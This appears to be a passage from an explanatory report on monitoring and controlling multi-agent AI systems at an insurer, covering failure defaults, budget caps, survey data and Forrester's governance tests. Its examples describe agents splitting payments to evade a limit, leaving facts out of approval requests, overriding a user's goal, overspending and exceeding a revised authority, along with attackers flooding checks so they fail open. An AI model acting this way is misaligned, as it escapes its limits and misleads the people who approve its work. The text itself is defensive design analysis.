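Much of the monitoring doesn't require reading the agents' messages. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* distinguishes tracing, which reconstructs one request, from watching for changes across many requests. The second relies on numbers such as how often two agents exchange messages, how long they take and how many errors occur. If the reporting agent suddenly began contacting the intake agent, the change would show up in these numbers. A storm would also change them, so the insurer should expect false alarms on its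 busiest days.

The insurer could therefore keep two logs. The ordinary one would contain the task identifier, the sender and recipient, the label, the model version and the cost. The other would hold the encrypted text for perhaps 30 days, and opening it would require a stated reason and a second person's approval. An investigator who discovered the roofer's leak after two months could still see which agents handled the claim, but not what they wrote.

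### Should a broken control block or allow?

When a control stops working, the software can refuse every call that depends on it or let calls through unchecked. The choice depends on whether wrongly refusing a call or wrongly allowing one would do more harm, and on whether anyone can reverse the mistake.

| What has failed | Best default for the insurer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Label check on the dashboard | Block | A report can wait a day, but nobody can take back a published diagnosis |
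| Recipient rules inside the claims department | Allow a short fixed list of fields | Claims work continues, and the dashboard check still applies |
| Authorisation server | Issue no new tokens, but accept existing ones until they expire | Work in progress can finish, and the risk lasts an hour at most |
| List of cancelled tokens | Block payments, but allow reading for a few minutes | A payment is harder to reverse than one more look at an open claim |
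| Test for model changes | Allow, and raise an alarm | A missed test isn't evidence that the model has changed |
| Gateway's list of approved models | Allow only the model the agent was already using | Any other choice could send data to the wrong provider |
| Shared budget | Allow a small reserve, then block | The reserve limits the loss |
| Logs | Store entries locally and continue, but block payments if this fails too | An unrecorded payment may be made twice |
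| Stop signal | Finish the current step, then pause | An agent that nobody can stop shouldn't start new work |

The budget control is the one whose response to an outage is least obvious. If the shared balance is unavailable, blocking all spending immediately would stop every claim because of a fault in the accounting software. Allowing all spending could be worse, as with the agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour. If each of the 200 agents may spend up to $2 during the outage, the insurer risks at most $400, provided that sub-agents draw on their parent agent's $2.

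Microsoft gives developers a similar choice even when the ledger is working. A strict check reads the shared ledger before every call and can refuse the call if the ledger doesn't respond. The default is faster because it reads a local copy and updates the shared ledger after the call. As a result, agents working at the same time can overspend slightly. The insurer could use the local copy in the morning, then switch to the strict check combined with budget reservations when less than $500 remains.

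Attackers can exploit controls that allow calls when a check fails. If flooding the label service with requests turned off the dashboard check, an attacker could cause a leak that way. This is a strong reason to block calls on failure wherever an outsider would gain from an unchecked call. The right default for one check can also depend on whether another is working. Letting a few fields through inside the claims department is reasonable only while the dashboard check works, so if both checks fail, the gateway should block both kinds of call.

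### Several platforms, several enforcement points

A single gateway is easiest to enforce when all agents run on one platform, but few companies seem to work that way. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of 107 enterprises by VentureBeat, a technology news site, in which 85% used two or more tools for orchestrating agents and 64% used three.

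The survey also asked how companies control agents' spending:

| Method | Share |
|---|---|
| Budget caps or rate limits built into a platform | 30% |
| A gateway the company built itself | 25% |
| Sending work to cheaper models | 25% |
| Checking logs afterwards | 21% |

Of the companies surveyed, 21% have no way to stop runaway spending in real time. Another 25% send work to cheaper models, which doesn't stop a runaway agent either, so the total would be 46% if those companies have no other control. But the answers add up to 101%, so each company apparently chose only one, and some of that 25% probably also have a cap but named the method they use most.

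This trade-press survey relies on what engineers and managers reported about their own companies. People who answer a technology site's questions about orchestration may be more involved with agents than most. Even a random sample of 107 would have a margin of error of about eight points, so the true share behind the 21% figure could be anywhere from 13% to 29%. Plumb notes that 18% of the largest companies and 23% of smaller ones relied only on checking afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

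The "three tools" may also share controls. The list of tools includes programming kits such as OpenAI's Agents SDK, and agents built with different kits can call models through the same gateway. Separate controls are a bigger problem with platforms that run the agents themselves, because a spending cap set in one platform doesn't cover the agents in another.

The insurer can depend less on any one platform by putting checks next to the systems it wants to protect. The medical records database, the payment system and the partner's dashboard can each refuse a call wherever the agent is running. The checks still need a common task identifier and a shared set of rules. They can't control model calls made inside a supplier's own cloud, so the insurer would have to limit the data it gives to agents that run there.

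Two thirds of the companies surveyed planned to change platforms within a year. After such a move, they would have to rebuild any control that exists only in the old platform's settings, while a check in the payment system would stay in place.

### Agents that belong to someone else

All these controls depend on the insurer being able to give orders to every agent. Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, organised their August 2026 report around what happens when that isn't possible. They distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations follow agreed rules, or agents meet in an open environment without a common authority.

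An organisation that governs all its agents can apply every control itself. Reid and colleagues suggest giving each running agent its own identifier and a named owner, and recording the full chain of actions. They also suggest narrowing authority at every handover and rechecking it before each sensitive action. Other proposals are to fix the format of messages between agents and to cap the number of sub-agents and the resources they use.

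They also propose limiting how many approvals one person handles, and adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. If the insurer's claims manager approved seven of ten deliberately faulty releases, the approval prompt would provide little protection. The report offers these controls as options. It draws on published research and conversations with companies, and doesn't measure how well the controls work together.

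When several organisations connect their agents, each can inspect and stop only its own. Suppose the insurer's partner used its own agent to read the dashboard. The insurer could stop its reporting agent, but it couldn't make the partner's agent delete the roofer's diagnosis or keep it from passing the diagnosis on. Each company's logs would also cover only its own systems. A contract could require both companies to use shared identifiers and sign their records. The partner's signature would show that it stood by its account of events, but the account could still be false.

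Mistakes also become harder to reverse. In one of the report's examples, a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 partway through a negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Inside one company, a manager could cancel the order, but in this case the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest a final confirmation and a cooling-off period for such deals.

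In an open environment, no organisation can issue identities that everyone must accept, and there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential has been cancelled. Credentials that expire quickly are a partial substitute for cancellation, but they suit long-running agents poorly. Nobody has the authority to halt a failure that spreads through many companies' agents. A company can either restrict its own agents to narrow tasks and have them trust no one they meet, or adopt voluntary standards that are still immature.

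The insurer may already be in this position without choosing it. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers changes when a customer sends an agent instead. The insurer's customer service agents might be talking to software that neither the insurer nor any agreement governs.

### Can outside controls govern an agent's reasoning?

*Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, an article from the research and advisory firm Forrester, argues that companies mostly control the systems around their agents. The credentials, logs and approvals they use were designed for software that follows instructions, but an agent can combine permitted actions into a forbidden result. The article proposes five tests of a company's controls.

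| Test | Forrester's example | Could software outside the agent catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a limit | With a limit of $1,000 per payment, an agent makes a $5,000 payment in five parts | Yes, by adding up payments for the same invoice |
| Combined data | An agent opens 200 customer records one at a time and compiles a database | Yes, by counting records, if sub-agents share the count |
| Several agents | Five agents contact the same customer on a day when the limit is one contact | Yes, by sharing a record of contacts |
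| Honest approval requests | An agent recommends a supplier to a manager but leaves out a lawsuit and a failed audit | Partly, by adding required facts to the request |
| Original goal | A user asks for the cheapest suitable hosting service, and the agent recommends a faster option that costs 40% more | Only by comparing the answer with the request |

The first three examples are failures of local checks, and preventing them doesn't require access to the agent's reasoning. Forrester describes a product that solves the payment problem by allowing only one process per invoice, and notes that it works without analyzing the agent's plan. This weakens the article's claim that all five problems remain unsolved.

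AWS's approach works best on such problems. A budget or payment rule outside the model produces the same result however the agent reasons, and persuasive text can't change it. Besides gateways, the lens includes practices for testing agents' performance and containing agents that behave unusually. AWS has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells many of the products the lens recommends.

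Forrester's case is stronger for the last two examples. The agent that leaves out the lawsuit uses an approved tool to send a truthful message to the right manager, so a gateway has no reason to block it. The insurer could face the same problem when a claims manager approves the release of a hail report. If the reporting agent chooses which sources to mention, it could leave out one that would have changed the manager's decision. Software should instead compile the list of sources from the labels and logs, although it can include only sources that the insurer has recorded.

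Companies can also try to control the agent's plan. One method takes planning away from the agent, which Forrester says turns the agent into "a glorified function call". Another checks the plan before the agent acts, but the agent may change it afterwards. Some products watch for unusual behaviour and stop a task partway through. A supplier's agent may not reveal its plan. Even when an agent writes out its reasoning, Reid and colleagues point out that the text may not match the strategy the agent follows, though they still consider the text one of the best sources for monitoring.

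Forrester recommends combining controls on credentials with controls on plans or behaviour where possible, since no supplier offers everything. For the hosting recommendation, that could mean asking a second model whether the answer fits the user's request. The second model may make the same mistakes as the first. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.
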